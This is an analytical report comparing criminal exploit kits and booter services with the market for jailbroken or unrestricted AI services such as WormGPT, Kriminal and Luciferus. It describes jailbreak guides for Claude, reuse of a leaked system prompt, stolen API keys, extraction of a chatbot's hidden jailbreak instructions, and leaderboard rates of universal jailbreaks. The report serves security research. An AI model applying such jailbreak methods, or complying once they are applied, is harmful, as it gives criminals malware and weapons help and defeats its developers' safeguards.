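Breaking into a stranger's computer through a web page takes uncommon skill, because someone has to find a flaw in the browser and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. From 2006, criminals packaged exploits for known flaws into exploit kits, programs that attack the browsers of people who visit a web page. People could run these kits without understanding how they worked. Researchers and security companies tracked the kits for about a decade and recorded their prices, users and decline.

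### From WebAttacker to Angler

Criminal toolkits go back to the 1990s, according to Symantec research described in *How Attack Toolkits Impact the Cyber-Underground* (Prince, 2011). The first exploit kit to reach the criminal underground was WebAttacker, in 2006 (Trend Micro, *Exploits as a Service*). It contained exploits for seven publicly known flaws, identified the browser and operating system of anyone who visited a malicious page, and recorded how often its attacks succeeded. Sellers advertised it for $15. Symantec guessed that the price was so low because nobody had sold anything like it before. MPack came out the same year at $1,000, though it later sold for much less.

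Buyers of these early kits paid once and ran the software on their own web server. Blackhole, released in 2010, could be rented. Its author supplied servers with the kit already installed, registered the web addresses, updated the exploits and provided customer support. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security company's research team, described the result as "cyberattacking for the masses". *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) is the source for the Phoenix and Blackhole prices below, and Trend Micro is the source for Neutrino's.

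| Kit | Date of price | Price | What the customer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAttacker | 2006 | $15 | Software |
| MPack | 2006 | $1,000 at first | Software |
| Phoenix | November 2009 | $400 | A licence for one web domain |
| Phoenix | By 2012 | From $2,200 | The newer version |
| Blackhole | 2012 | $50 for an hour, up to $500 for a month | A ready-made server, updates and support |
| Neutrino | 2016 | $7,000 a month | Rental of the kit |

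Exploit kits became easier to use and much more expensive. Neutrino's operators charged $3,500 a month until its rival Angler began to fade in 2016, then doubled the price. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 also reported that kits cost about twice as much on average as they had two years earlier. Because the skill barrier includes money, these prices kept part of it in place. Someone with neither skill nor savings couldn't afford $7,000 a month, but a criminal already making money from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, could rent a kit without learning anything about browsers.

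### The people behind an attack

Grier and colleagues traced how victims' computers were infected. A victim opened an ordinary website that criminals had tampered with, and the page sent the browser through several other pages to a server running the kit. The kit checked the browser and its add-ons, tried a matching exploit and, if it worked, installed a program the kit's customer had chosen. Different people could supply each part of this chain.

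Kit makers often exploited flaws that people outside cybercrime had found. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reported that a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits examined 18 exploits from the top 20 kits. The crucial code in every one came from a security researcher's publication, a security firm's blog post or an attack built for espionage. Kit makers also copied each other. *Exploit Kits*, published on Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, found that different kits shared 41% of the flaws they exploited, and that Phoenix reused a lot of material from two much older kits.

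So for years the discovery cost, F in the earlier cost-per-user formula, was close to zero for many kit makers because someone else had already paid it. That began to change for the best exploits. According to Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013), by January 2013 Blackhole's author was buying custom exploits for a more expensive kit that far fewer people could get. This is what we would expect from Herley and Florêncio's argument about open criminal markets, since the valuable exploits went to a small circle while everyone else rented Blackhole.

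Other criminals sold web traffic. One service paid website owners between $0.80 and $3 per thousand visits and sent those visitors to Blackhole servers. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed it infecting 9–14% of visitors, though Grier and colleagues acknowledged that this rate is anecdotal. At $3 per thousand visits, the traffic cost about two or three cents per infected computer, before the cost of the kit and the traffic seller's profit.

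Some traffic sellers sold the whole process as a single service. A customer supplied a malicious program and paid for each computer that ended up running it, without using a kit themselves. The customer didn't need to know about flaws or web servers, but still needed the program and some way to profit from it.

### How widely criminals used kits

Most of the figures on market share come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. Symantec reported that MPack made up 48% of the toolkits it detected on malicious websites between July 2009 and June 2010, followed by NeoSploit with 31% and Zeus with 19%. Kaspersky used a public list of malicious sites covering the period from January 2009 and ranked Phoenix and Eleonore first. The periods overlap but the rankings differ, so the shares probably depend heavily on whose sensors collected the data. Symantec also counted a broader category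 of toolkits, including Zeus, which isn't a browser exploit kit.

Grier and colleagues, who included academics and several Google employees, used a more transparent method. They took about 77,000 web addresses that Google's Safe Browsing had flagged as malicious in spring 2012 and a crowd-sourced list of kit addresses. They collected over 10,000 distinct programs that these sites tried to install and ran them on isolated machines to see what each did. They identified the kits from patterns in the web addresses and from copies of the kits' own code.

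Blackhole accounted for 29% of the domains that delivered the attacks. A little over 47% of the websites that led victims to an attack ended at a recognisable kit. That figure is safer than the one in the paper's summary, which links nine kits to 92% of malicious addresses, because the paper's detailed breakdown shows that nearly half of the websites linked directly to a malicious file, with no kit that the researchers could identify.

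The researchers also compared browser attacks with other ways of spreading malware. They found at least 32 malware families spreading through browsers, including the most notorious ones then active. The email attachments they collected mostly contained worms nearly nine years old, which their operators had long since lost control of. Serious criminals, in other words, had moved to kits or to services that relied on them.

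By 2015 Angler had become the dominant exploit kit. The security company Sophos estimated that Angler's share of kit use rose from under 23% in September 2014 to over 82% in May 2015, according to Dark Reading's *Angler Climbing To Top Of Exploit Heap* (2015). These shares don't measure the number of attacks or how many succeeded.

None of these measurements show how many people committed crimes they could not have committed without a kit, which is what matters most for the skill barrier. A thousand experienced criminals using Blackhole to save time would produce much the same measurements as a thousand beginners. Marc Fossi, who edited Symantec's report, argued that kits let novices run sophisticated campaigns, just as web design software lets people build a site without writing code. That is plausible, and the range of malware Blackhole installed suggests that it had many separate customers.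 But 92% of the domains leading to Incognito, the second most popular kit, delivered the same program, SpyEye, so Incognito looks less like a tool that opened crime to anyone.

### What criminals could not buy

If packaging had removed the need for skill altogether, a newcomer could have bought every part of a criminal business. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, tested this on eight anonymous online markets, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. They broke the main kinds of profitable cybercrime into 13 components, such as malware, hosting and ways of turning stolen data into cash. They used a text classifier to sort about 44,000 listings from 2011 to 2017 and estimated sales from the number of buyer reviews.

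They found nothing on sale for three components, including customer support for handling victims. The other ten were available, but trade in them was very uneven.

| Component | Listings | Estimated revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cashing out, including stolen card details | 12,125 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites and related services | 664 | $286,405 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 |
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 125 | $46,904 |
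| Exploits | 115 | $17,603 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,182 |

Cashing out brought in about 93% of the revenue from all ten components. Exploits brought in less than $18,000 in six years, at a median price of just over $5, and were mostly routine material such as malicious Office documents. Some of the popular botnet listings were tutorials, and van Wegberg and colleagues point out that selling a guide is different from doing the work for the buyer.

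The $18,000 is weak evidence about exploit kits, because criminals sold kits on forums rather than on these markets, according to Trend Micro. Van Wegberg and colleagues also acknowledge that anonymous markets are poorly suited to subscriptions and non-English services. But their broader argument doesn't depend on exploits. The FBI put ransomware profits at over $1 billion in 2016, and most of the parts for a ransomware business appeared to be on sale. If buying the parts were enough, the profits should have drawn in newcomers and caused a boom in sales of those parts. The researchers saw growth but no boom, and concluded that something was still hard to outsource. The argument is indirect, since newcomers could have bought the parts elsewhere.

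Some of the work that was hard to outsource came after the break-in. Allodi and Etalle (2018), in *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, distinguish packaged attacks, which work on any computer with the right flaw, from tailored ones, which somebody has to adapt to a particular target. In the attack on Ukraine's power grid, the hackers at first got into only the power companies' office networks, and they spent months exploring before they could reach the systems that controlled the electricity.

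Allodi and Etalle put this into a small model. An attack is worth V in total, and the first stage, where packaged tools are enough, yields a share α of it at a cost of C₁. The second stage costs a further C₂, succeeds with probability p and pays off only after a time t, so its value shrinks at a rate δ that reflects the attacker's impatience:

profit from stage one only = αV − C₁

profit from both stages = αV − C₁ + p(1 − α)V × e^(−δt) − C₂

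The simulation set V at 1,000, C₁ at 100, C₂ at 200, and both p and δ at 0.8. If the first stage is worth a fifth of the total, an attacker who stops there earns 100. Continuing would earn 540 if the second stage took no time, 188 if it took one unit of time and 29 if it took two, so an impatient attacker facing a long second stage would stop early. A very patient attacker, with δ at 0.1, would still earn about 424 after two units of time. In this model, packaging mostly increases quick, shallow attacks, while people with time and resources still carry out the deeper ones.

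### Old exploits and unpatched computers

Kits did not need the newest exploits. The studies that Allodi and Etalle reviewed found that each kit contained at most five to ten exploits, and later only three or four. Kaspersky found that most of the flaws they targeted were old and all had patches. Allodi's *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that most exploits in a Russian criminal market went on sale around four months after the flaw became public. Fossi observed that many kits tried their older exploits first and used a newer one only if those failed, which hid the newer ones from defenders for longer.

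Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, offer an economic explanation. Building an exploit is expensive, while reusing one costs almost nothing. An attacker who goes after large numbers of computers will therefore put off building a new exploit as long as

C/(rN) > δ/(λ + δ) × (θ₂ − θ₁)

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, N is the number of computers the attacker could target, and r is the revenue from each. The attacker's current exploits work on a share θ₁ of those computers, and the new one would raise that share to θ₂. Owners patch at the rate λ, and δ is again impatience.

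Suppose a new exploit costs $20,000, there are a million possible targets worth $1 each, and λ equals δ. The left side is 0.02, so the new exploit has to add more than 4% of the computers to be worth building. If it attacks the same version of the same program as the old one, it adds nothing and is never worth building.

The researchers checked this against attacks that Symantec's products had detected on more than a million computers, following each computer for up to three years. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. Attackers also seldom used two exploits against one version of a program. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was nearly a copy of the first and so would have taken very little work to build.

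The pattern fits the theory, but the regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in the number of computers attacked. Symantec also recorded only the attacks its products recognised, which probably overrepresents old exploits. Alternatively, new exploits may have been slow to appear because few people could write good ones and those few were busy. Allodi and colleagues consider this unlikely because many sellers were competing. Under either explanation, anything that made exploits easier to write would shorten the wait for new ones.

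Attackers can also switch quickly when somebody gives them a better tool. Szappanos (2018) found that 96% of attacks through Microsoft Office documents in the first quarter of 2018 used flaws no more than a year old. Three new programs for building such documents were behind 75% of the attacks, and criminals had completely abandoned the older builders. Individual attackers may be as averse to work as ever, but a single toolmaker can do the work for them.

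### Why kits declined

Police arrested Blackhole's alleged operators in October 2013, and Blackhole collapsed. There were still unpatched browsers and demand for ways into them, and other kits took Blackhole's customers. Within two years, Angler was more dominant than Blackhole had been in Grier and colleagues' data.

Angler disappeared in June 2016. Russian police had just arrested a group that used a program called Lurk to steal from banks, and Kaspersky, which had helped with the investigation, later said that the same group had been behind Angler. The arrests are the most likely reason it disappeared so suddenly. Neutrino's price doubled, which suggests that customers were still eager for a replacement, but this time no successor grew to Angler's size.

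Changes in browsers probably explain the difference. Browser makers had increasingly begun to install updates automatically, which shortened the life of every exploit, and to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, so one flaw was often no longer enough. *Security* (2018), a paper on how much protection software needs, says that built-in defences like these made mass attacks possible only for increasingly sophisticated attackers. In the earlier formula, F rose and the number of vulnerable computers fell. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) also found that the arrival of new exploits depended more on how often people updated the software than on how long a flaw had been public.

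Flash, Adobe's browser add-on for video and games, also mattered. Trend Micro named it as the software that kits attacked most often, and counted more than a billion systems with it installed. Browsers started to block Flash content by default around 2016, which is a more likely explanation for the fall that year than the end of Adobe's support. Adobe supported Flash until the end of 2020, long after Angler had gone.

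Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of arrests from those of better browsers, and two disappearances are limited evidence. Still, the market recovered after the 2013 arrests, when vulnerable browsers were plentiful, but not after the 2016 arrests, when they were getting scarce. This suggests that particular kits vanished when they did because of arrests, but that whether anything could replace them depended on how secure browsers had become. Criminals kept packaging exploits, as the document builders that Szappanos studied in 2018 show, but for software that was easier to attack than a modern browser.

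### Takedowns of rented attacks

Booters, which are services that flood websites with traffic for a fee, give better evidence of how long the effects of police action last, because researchers can count attacks before and after it. They are also among the most ready-made criminal services. One booter, IPStresser, had more than two million registered users and launched 30 million attacks, according to prosecutors cited by Krebs on Security.

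In December 2018 the FBI seized the web domains of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which tracked booter websites before and after the seizure, found that three days later one of them was back under a new name and among the million most popular sites.

A larger campaign started in December 2022, when US authorities seized about four dozen domains, including IPStresser's. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects using visits to the seized sites, millions of attack records and chats among users. Attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave of seizures, but the effect was gone within about six weeks. A second wave had minimal effect, possibly because operators who had been through one seizure were better prepared for the next.

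The U.S. Department of Justice announced nine more seizures in May 2025, and an international operation took 53 domains in April 2026, according to news coverage that the network security company Aviatrix lists. European police also emailed 75,000 people to ask them to stop.

A web domain is one of the cheapest parts of a booter to replace, which may explain why the effect was so short. Losing the person who runs the servers should do more damage, because Collier and colleagues found few competent people willing to do that work. In *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, some of the researchers behind the 2025 study set a more modest goal. They would count it as a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers and gamers. That would mean raising the skill barrier again by making the packaged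 tool unreliable enough that casual users give up.

### How far the comparison with language models holds

Exploit kits relied on the delay between a patch's release and its installation. In Allodi and colleagues' model, the number of computers an exploit still works on after time t is Nθe^(−λt), where N is the number of computers, θ is the share vulnerable at the start, and λ is the patching rate. If half of the vulnerable owners patch each year, an exploit that works on a million computers today will still work on 250,000 in two years. A fix to a hosted model reaches everybody on the protected routes at once, so they don't remain vulnerable while waiting to install it. For copies of an open-weight model that people keep, λ is zero, so the number of vulnerable copies doesn't fall.

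The exploits in most kits were public and had patches available, but they still made money for years. Allodi and Massacci found that attackers typically used an exploit for about two years before replacing it. A public jailbreak for a hosted model should remain useful for a much shorter time. Anthropic responded to the Amazon jailbreak in 19 days.

Attacks using previously secret software flaws increased by five orders of magnitude after researchers revealed the flaws, according to a study that *Security* cites, because attackers rushed to use them before many people had patched them. Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model helps toolmakers in much the same way as publishing flaws helped the makers of exploit kits, whereas the developer of a hosted model can block a jailbreak before anyone publishes it.

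The comparison is weaker when it comes to victims. A kit had to reach thousands of strangers' computers, and infecting about one in ten was profitable. When automatic updates lowered that fraction, the business shrank. Someone who wants harmful help from a language model needs only one model that will give it, so gradual improvement in the models most people use wouldn't hinder them. Even if 99% of users move to a safer version of an open-weight model, a misuser can keep an old copy.

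Blocking attackers' access may not stop attacks on models any more than it stopped attacks on browsers. In Grier and colleagues' data, the domains that hosted exploits lasted a median of only two and a half hours, but the kits' operators stayed in business by registering new ones. Banning accounts will have the same weakness if new accounts are as cheap as new domains.

It is also unclear how many new attackers a ready-made technique creates. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players attacked each other's language models with prompt injection, text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions. Receiving a successful attack made almost no difference to whether the target attacked someone else within a week. Among targets who did attack, however, receiving a successful attack was associated with a 31-percentage-point higher chance of reusing the text they had received.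 So a working technique spread mainly among people who were already attacking. The game is a poor test of complete beginners because only 77 of its 3,244 attackers had received an attack before making their first, and copying a text takes more work than paying for a service.

The history of exploit kits is most informative about crimes with many potential customers. Blackhole's developer could spend money on exploits and support because many people wanted to infect computers and could profit from it within days. Fraud and routine hacking with language models attract similar customers. Biological weapons attract very few, so a seller could spread the cost of discovery across hardly any buyers, and each buyer would still face the execution barrier.

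## What bypassed or unrestricted AI services are sold, and do they work?

Sellers on criminal forums advertise AI services such as WormGPT and Kriminal, promising answers that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to give. Some sellers pass their customers' questions to a mainstream model with a jailbreak already applied. Others run an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Some sell stolen or resold accounts, and some take the money and deliver nothing. Customers can seldom tell from an advertisement which of these they will get, so the best evidence comes from researchers who bought access or examined how a product worked.

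### The first services

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, up to October 2023. Only 25 advertised AI services, for 14 products. The study's total of 212 services, mentioned earlier, also includes 198 chatbots that people had set up on two public hosting sites, so the criminal market was much smaller than that total suggests.

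The researchers obtained nine of the 14 products, seven of them by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT, three of the most expensive, but never received access. Three of the ten purchases therefore failed, a far lower rate than the 80% of sellers who are dishonest in Herley and Florêncio's example, though ten purchases is a tiny sample.

Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, totaling $28,325, to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses over less than two months in 2023. Its maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service was becoming "a more controlled environment". Customers had been trying to use it for ransomware and phishing scams, so the project had started adding its own restrictions. It later announced that it was closing because of media pressure.

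Most of these products were another developer's model under a new name. Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven of them. Six ran on OpenAI models and one on a version of Meta's Llama 2 without refusals. Three of the six used older OpenAI models that the researchers class as uncensored, so those sellers had little need for a jailbreak.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, quotes a 2024 post by people who said they had built a widely reported criminal chatbot. They called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT or by downloading GPT-J 6B, the small open-weight model it ran on. Hughes and colleagues withhold the product's name and alter the wording of the posts they quote. The team was complaining about its press coverage, which gave it a reason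 to play the product down, but its description fits what Lin and colleagues found inside the other products.

### What buyers got for their money

Lin and colleagues gave each of the nine services the same requests for malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. For six of them, price was a poor guide to how well the service performed.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Code responses that compiled | Email responses that were readable |
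|---|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 87% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 93% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 50% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 100% |

Code can compile without doing anything useful. Two security professionals checked 30 of the programs that had compiled and escaped detection by antivirus products, and found that 26 were malicious. Those 26 did things like delete files or steal browser cookies.

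The services did much worse when a task required an attack on a particular target. The researchers installed a piece of call-centre software on their own machine and asked the services for programs that exploited two known flaws in it. The services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. More than a third of those 22 just printed a description of the flaw.

The phishing emails from these services were also mediocre. In a test, 83 participants recognised 78% of them as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before ChatGPT existed. The participants saw no sender addresses, so the test compared only the text.

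These results are from 2023, and the models behind them are now obsolete. A reseller's product improves whenever the underlying model does, with no extra skill from the seller, so services sold today may write better code. The loose connection between price and quality is more likely to have lasted, because buyers still can't inspect what they are buying.

By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the models they relied on, and two when their websites went down. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so counting advertisements to measure this market would include many products that nobody can use.

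New products were also scarce for a while. Sophos reported ten criminal chatbots in November 2023, but its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* describes only three new ones on the same forums over the following year. The link for one didn't work, and a forum user dismissed another as no different from normal ChatGPT.

Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* covered two services that reused the WormGPT name after the original was gone, one advertised in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Researchers at Cato Networks, a network security company, tested both and found that one ran on Mistral's Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok. They told The Record that both were adaptations of existing models rather than models built from scratch.

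### Stolen accounts and the Storm-2139 lawsuit

A seller who uses somebody else's account avoids paying the developer and loses very little if the developer bans the account. The best-documented case is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. It abused services including Azure OpenAI, which gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's models.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* reports that, according to Microsoft, members of the network used customer login credentials exposed in public sources to get into customers' accounts. They altered what the services would do and resold the access. Information Security Buzz describes a network of creators who built the tools, providers who distributed them, and users who made the forbidden content. According to CyberScoop, the users produced thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and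 OpenAI's rules, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

Users of this service did not need the skill to steal credentials or get past safeguards. They also faced hardly any execution barrier, because a sexual image of a real person can do harm as soon as somebody shares it, whereas someone who buys malicious code still has to get it onto a victim's computer.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website that the network relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) announced an amended complaint that named the tools' four main developers, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The Record reported that Microsoft had also traced two members of the network to Illinois and Florida but withheld their names. The claims about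 what the defendants did are allegations in a civil case, as the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, makes clear.

The lawsuit revealed the identities of several people and took a website away from the network. Its effect on misuse is unknown, because images that people make privately on stolen accounts are much harder to count than booter attacks.

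The wider trade in accounts continued. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, from 2026, describes sellers offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through brokered API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Hughes and colleagues also found an active resale market, partly because forum users kept hitting the usage limits on their own accounts. A resold account has the same safeguards as any other, so it helps only buyers who already have a jailbreak or whose requests the model wouldn't refuse. It mainly reduces what a ban costs the user, which lowers the individual cost m in the earlier formula.

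### Reselling Claude and Grok in 2026

Security companies described three new products in detail between July and September 2026.

| Product | Advertised price | Model underneath | What the buyer does | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Pentest Checker | Free keys for the first 50 testers | Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5, according to the seller | Names a website, then acts on the report | The seller's claims and a public gallery of scans |
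| Kriminal | Free, or $12.99 to $99 a month | Mostly Grok | Types requests | Researchers used it, but published no test of its malicious code |
| Luciferus | $35 to $75 a month on a forum, $22 to $47.14 on its website | Possibly Qwen | Types requests, then gets any code working | It wrote one malicious program, which nobody ran |

Someone using the name Trim built AI Pentest Checker, which scans a website for weaknesses and writes a report. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026, Cato Networks) traces the tool's history on a Russian-language forum. Trim first posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus to build a reputation. Maor dates the guide to 13 March, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 31 March. Trim returned with the finished product on 21 June. In about three months, the technique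 had gone from a written guide to a program that other people could use.

It is hard to tell how much Claude adds. The product also contains 14 conventional scanning tools, which would find many weaknesses even if Claude refused every request. Trim claimed that the product could assess a target in under ten minutes, but Maor reports no independent test. Another forum user confirmed that the methods in Trim's guide worked, but the guide also recommended several other models for when Claude refused, so the jailbreaks can't have been fully reliable.

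Maor was particularly worried that Trim claimed to have adapted a leaked system prompt from Fable 5. A system prompt is hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Maor overstates its importance by calling it the primary means of telling Fable 5 what it must never do, since reading the prompt doesn't remove the model's refusal training or its classifiers. Trim also says the product runs on Opus 4.8, which is older and less heavily defended than Fable 5.

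This fits Anthropic's own records. The misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, with a single exception among the newer Fable and Mythos classes. But Fable 5 came out only in June, and the records include only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

Trim's guide also pointed readers to black-market Claude API keys for $4, so replacing ten banned keys would cost an attacker $40. Steady access probably costs more, because keys that cheap may be stolen or nearly out of credit. Maor gives no figures for customers or revenue and does not report any action against Trim's accounts.

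Kriminal is closer to an ordinary consumer product, with a public website, a monthly subscription and a cryptocurrency checkout. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that it was a jailbreak of another company's model, accessed through an API, although its operators advertised it to criminals as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, read the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. The code listed the outside suppliers by name, with Grok as the main model for all chats. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok when the researchers asked what it was.

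SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reasonably treats Kriminal's link to Grok as the strongest finding in the research because two methods support it. The methods agree on the developer but not on the model, since the code listed versions of Grok 3 and the chatbot called itself Grok 4. The evidence about Claude is weaker still, because the code offered it for long documents but didn't show how Kriminal got access to it.

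The models that Kriminal's code named in full, Grok 3, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, were far behind Fable 5 and its rivals by August 2026. Kriminal is therefore weak evidence for ThreatDown's claim that criminals can rent frontier AI for $12.99 a month.

Kriminal's usage figures are also modest. Kriminal claimed on its website to have handled more than 18,400 messages and to have more than 2,300 active users. Nobody has verified those figures, but they imply an average of about eight messages per user. The cheapest paid plan allows about 200 a month, so most of those users were probably trying it out.

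ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to take down because its hosting, payments and models come from separate companies, none of which can see the whole operation. That may protect the website, but the service still depends on suppliers that can cut it off. OpenAI ended three of the 2023 services just by retiring old models, and Grok's developer could close Kriminal's accounts at any time, forcing the operators to find new accounts or a different model. Grok's terms forbid both jailbreaking and reselling its answers, but according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), no action against the accounts had been publicly reported when the research came out.

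Kriminal's operators also failed to keep their method secret. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot for its hidden instructions, it supplied them in full, including the jailbreak. In 2023, Lin and colleagues similarly recovered the hidden instructions of 54 of the 55 public chatbots that concealed them. So selling only a chatbot's answers doesn't reliably keep its jailbreak secret. A rival can often copy the jailbreak for the price of a subscription, and the underlying model's developer can get a copy to test its safeguards against.

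### Selling an open-weight model

Luciferus doesn't depend on a jailbreak that a developer could block. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos researchers saw it advertised on 24 August. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this, and judged with low confidence that Luciferus was built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba.

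Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control somebody else's computer. Luciferus supplied the code and an explanation in Russian. This supports the seller's claim that it answers direct requests for malware, but it is weak evidence of quality because the researchers did not run the code and simple trojans have been freely available for decades. A buyer would still have to get the program working, hide it from antivirus software and trick somebody into installing it.

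The seller's two price lists differ in both plan names and prices. The seller may have been careless or in the middle of changing prices, but Sophos offered no explanation. The account behind the advertisement was four months old and had published 21 posts, which gave buyers little reputation to rely on.

If Luciferus does run on Qwen, Alibaba can't switch it off. It could still disappear if the seller loses interest or stops paying for servers, as two of the 2023 services did when their websites closed. Its customers could then run a similar model themselves if they had the hardware and some technical knowledge, so they are paying mostly for convenience. Other sellers also use open-weight models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study, found uncensored ones inside hundreds of malicious applications.

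The convenience these services sell has become cheaper. The monthly subscriptions that Lin and colleagues recorded in 2023 cost between about $65 and $199. In August 2026, MessiahGPT started at $8 a month, with 50 free queries, according to Paubox. Its sellers promise ransomware and phishing kits (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). The plans have different limits, so the prices aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect prices to fall when a seller needs little more than a website and somebody else's model, and competitors can easily set up the same thing.

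### How far to trust the reports

Most accounts of these services come from companies that sell protection against cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues warn that such companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. ThreatDown's post on Kriminal, for instance, ends by promoting a longer report with the warning that readers have six months to prepare.

The incentive affects the companies' conclusions more than their technical findings. Kriminal's dependence on Grok was visible in code that anyone could inspect. ThreatDown also claims that such tools give frontier AI to anyone "regardless of skill", but supporting that would require a test with unskilled people, and ThreatDown reported none. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* likewise describes uncensored AI as lowering the technical barrier to cybercrime, based on one program that nobody ran. Sophos' *AI in the underground*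 is more careful, acknowledging that many sellers' claims are unvalidated and that some sellers use AI mainly as a marketing label.

Hughes and colleagues, whose forum data run to December 2025, found no significant evidence that people had succeeded in using these products to learn hacking or build working tools. Much of the discussion consisted of requests for free access. Interest in purpose-built criminal models had fallen since early 2024, and forum users had largely turned to jailbreaking mainstream ones. ReliaQuest, another security company, also found that forum users now discuss purpose-built criminal models less often. By late 2024, jailbreaks of mainstream models usually worked for no more than a week.

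However, people who make money with a service have little reason to announce it, and the most capable criminals may buy from people they already know. At least one hands-on review was also favourable. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested a criminal AI service for Trend Micro and concluded that its malicious code could be used as it was or as the basis for something more damaging. The testers were professionals who could recognise good code and fix bad code, so a beginner with the same subscription might not get as far.

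## How much of the attacker's skill can an AI model replace?

A beginner who buys a jailbreaking tool still depends on its maker. An automated attacker, a program or AI model that searches for jailbreaks with little human guidance, could reduce that dependence by finding new jailbreaks when the old ones stop working. Somebody still has to build it, run it and judge whether the answers it extracts are good. Automation has replaced more of the skill needed to run an attack than the skill needed to build the attacker or judge its answers, at least against weakly defended models.

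### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is useful evidence because it compares competing models under the same attacks. The team gathered 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The team tested the combinations on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, using several hundred thousand automated prompts.

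There were 72 requests for help with each of five subjects: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, and explosive weapons. The team first tried every combination on eight requests per subject and dropped the combinations that failed on more than half. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it eventually succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in any one subject.

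| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

Biology was much harder to break. The cost estimates include no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is wrong to claim that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every subject. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but none were for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

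Some requests needed no jailbreak. When the team sent each request to Grok 4.5 ten times in its original wording, the model gave a harmful answer at least once for 15 of the 360. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Fable 5 for none. Anyone can repeat a question ten times, so getting a harmful answer to those 15 requests took almost no skill.

### What the prices mean

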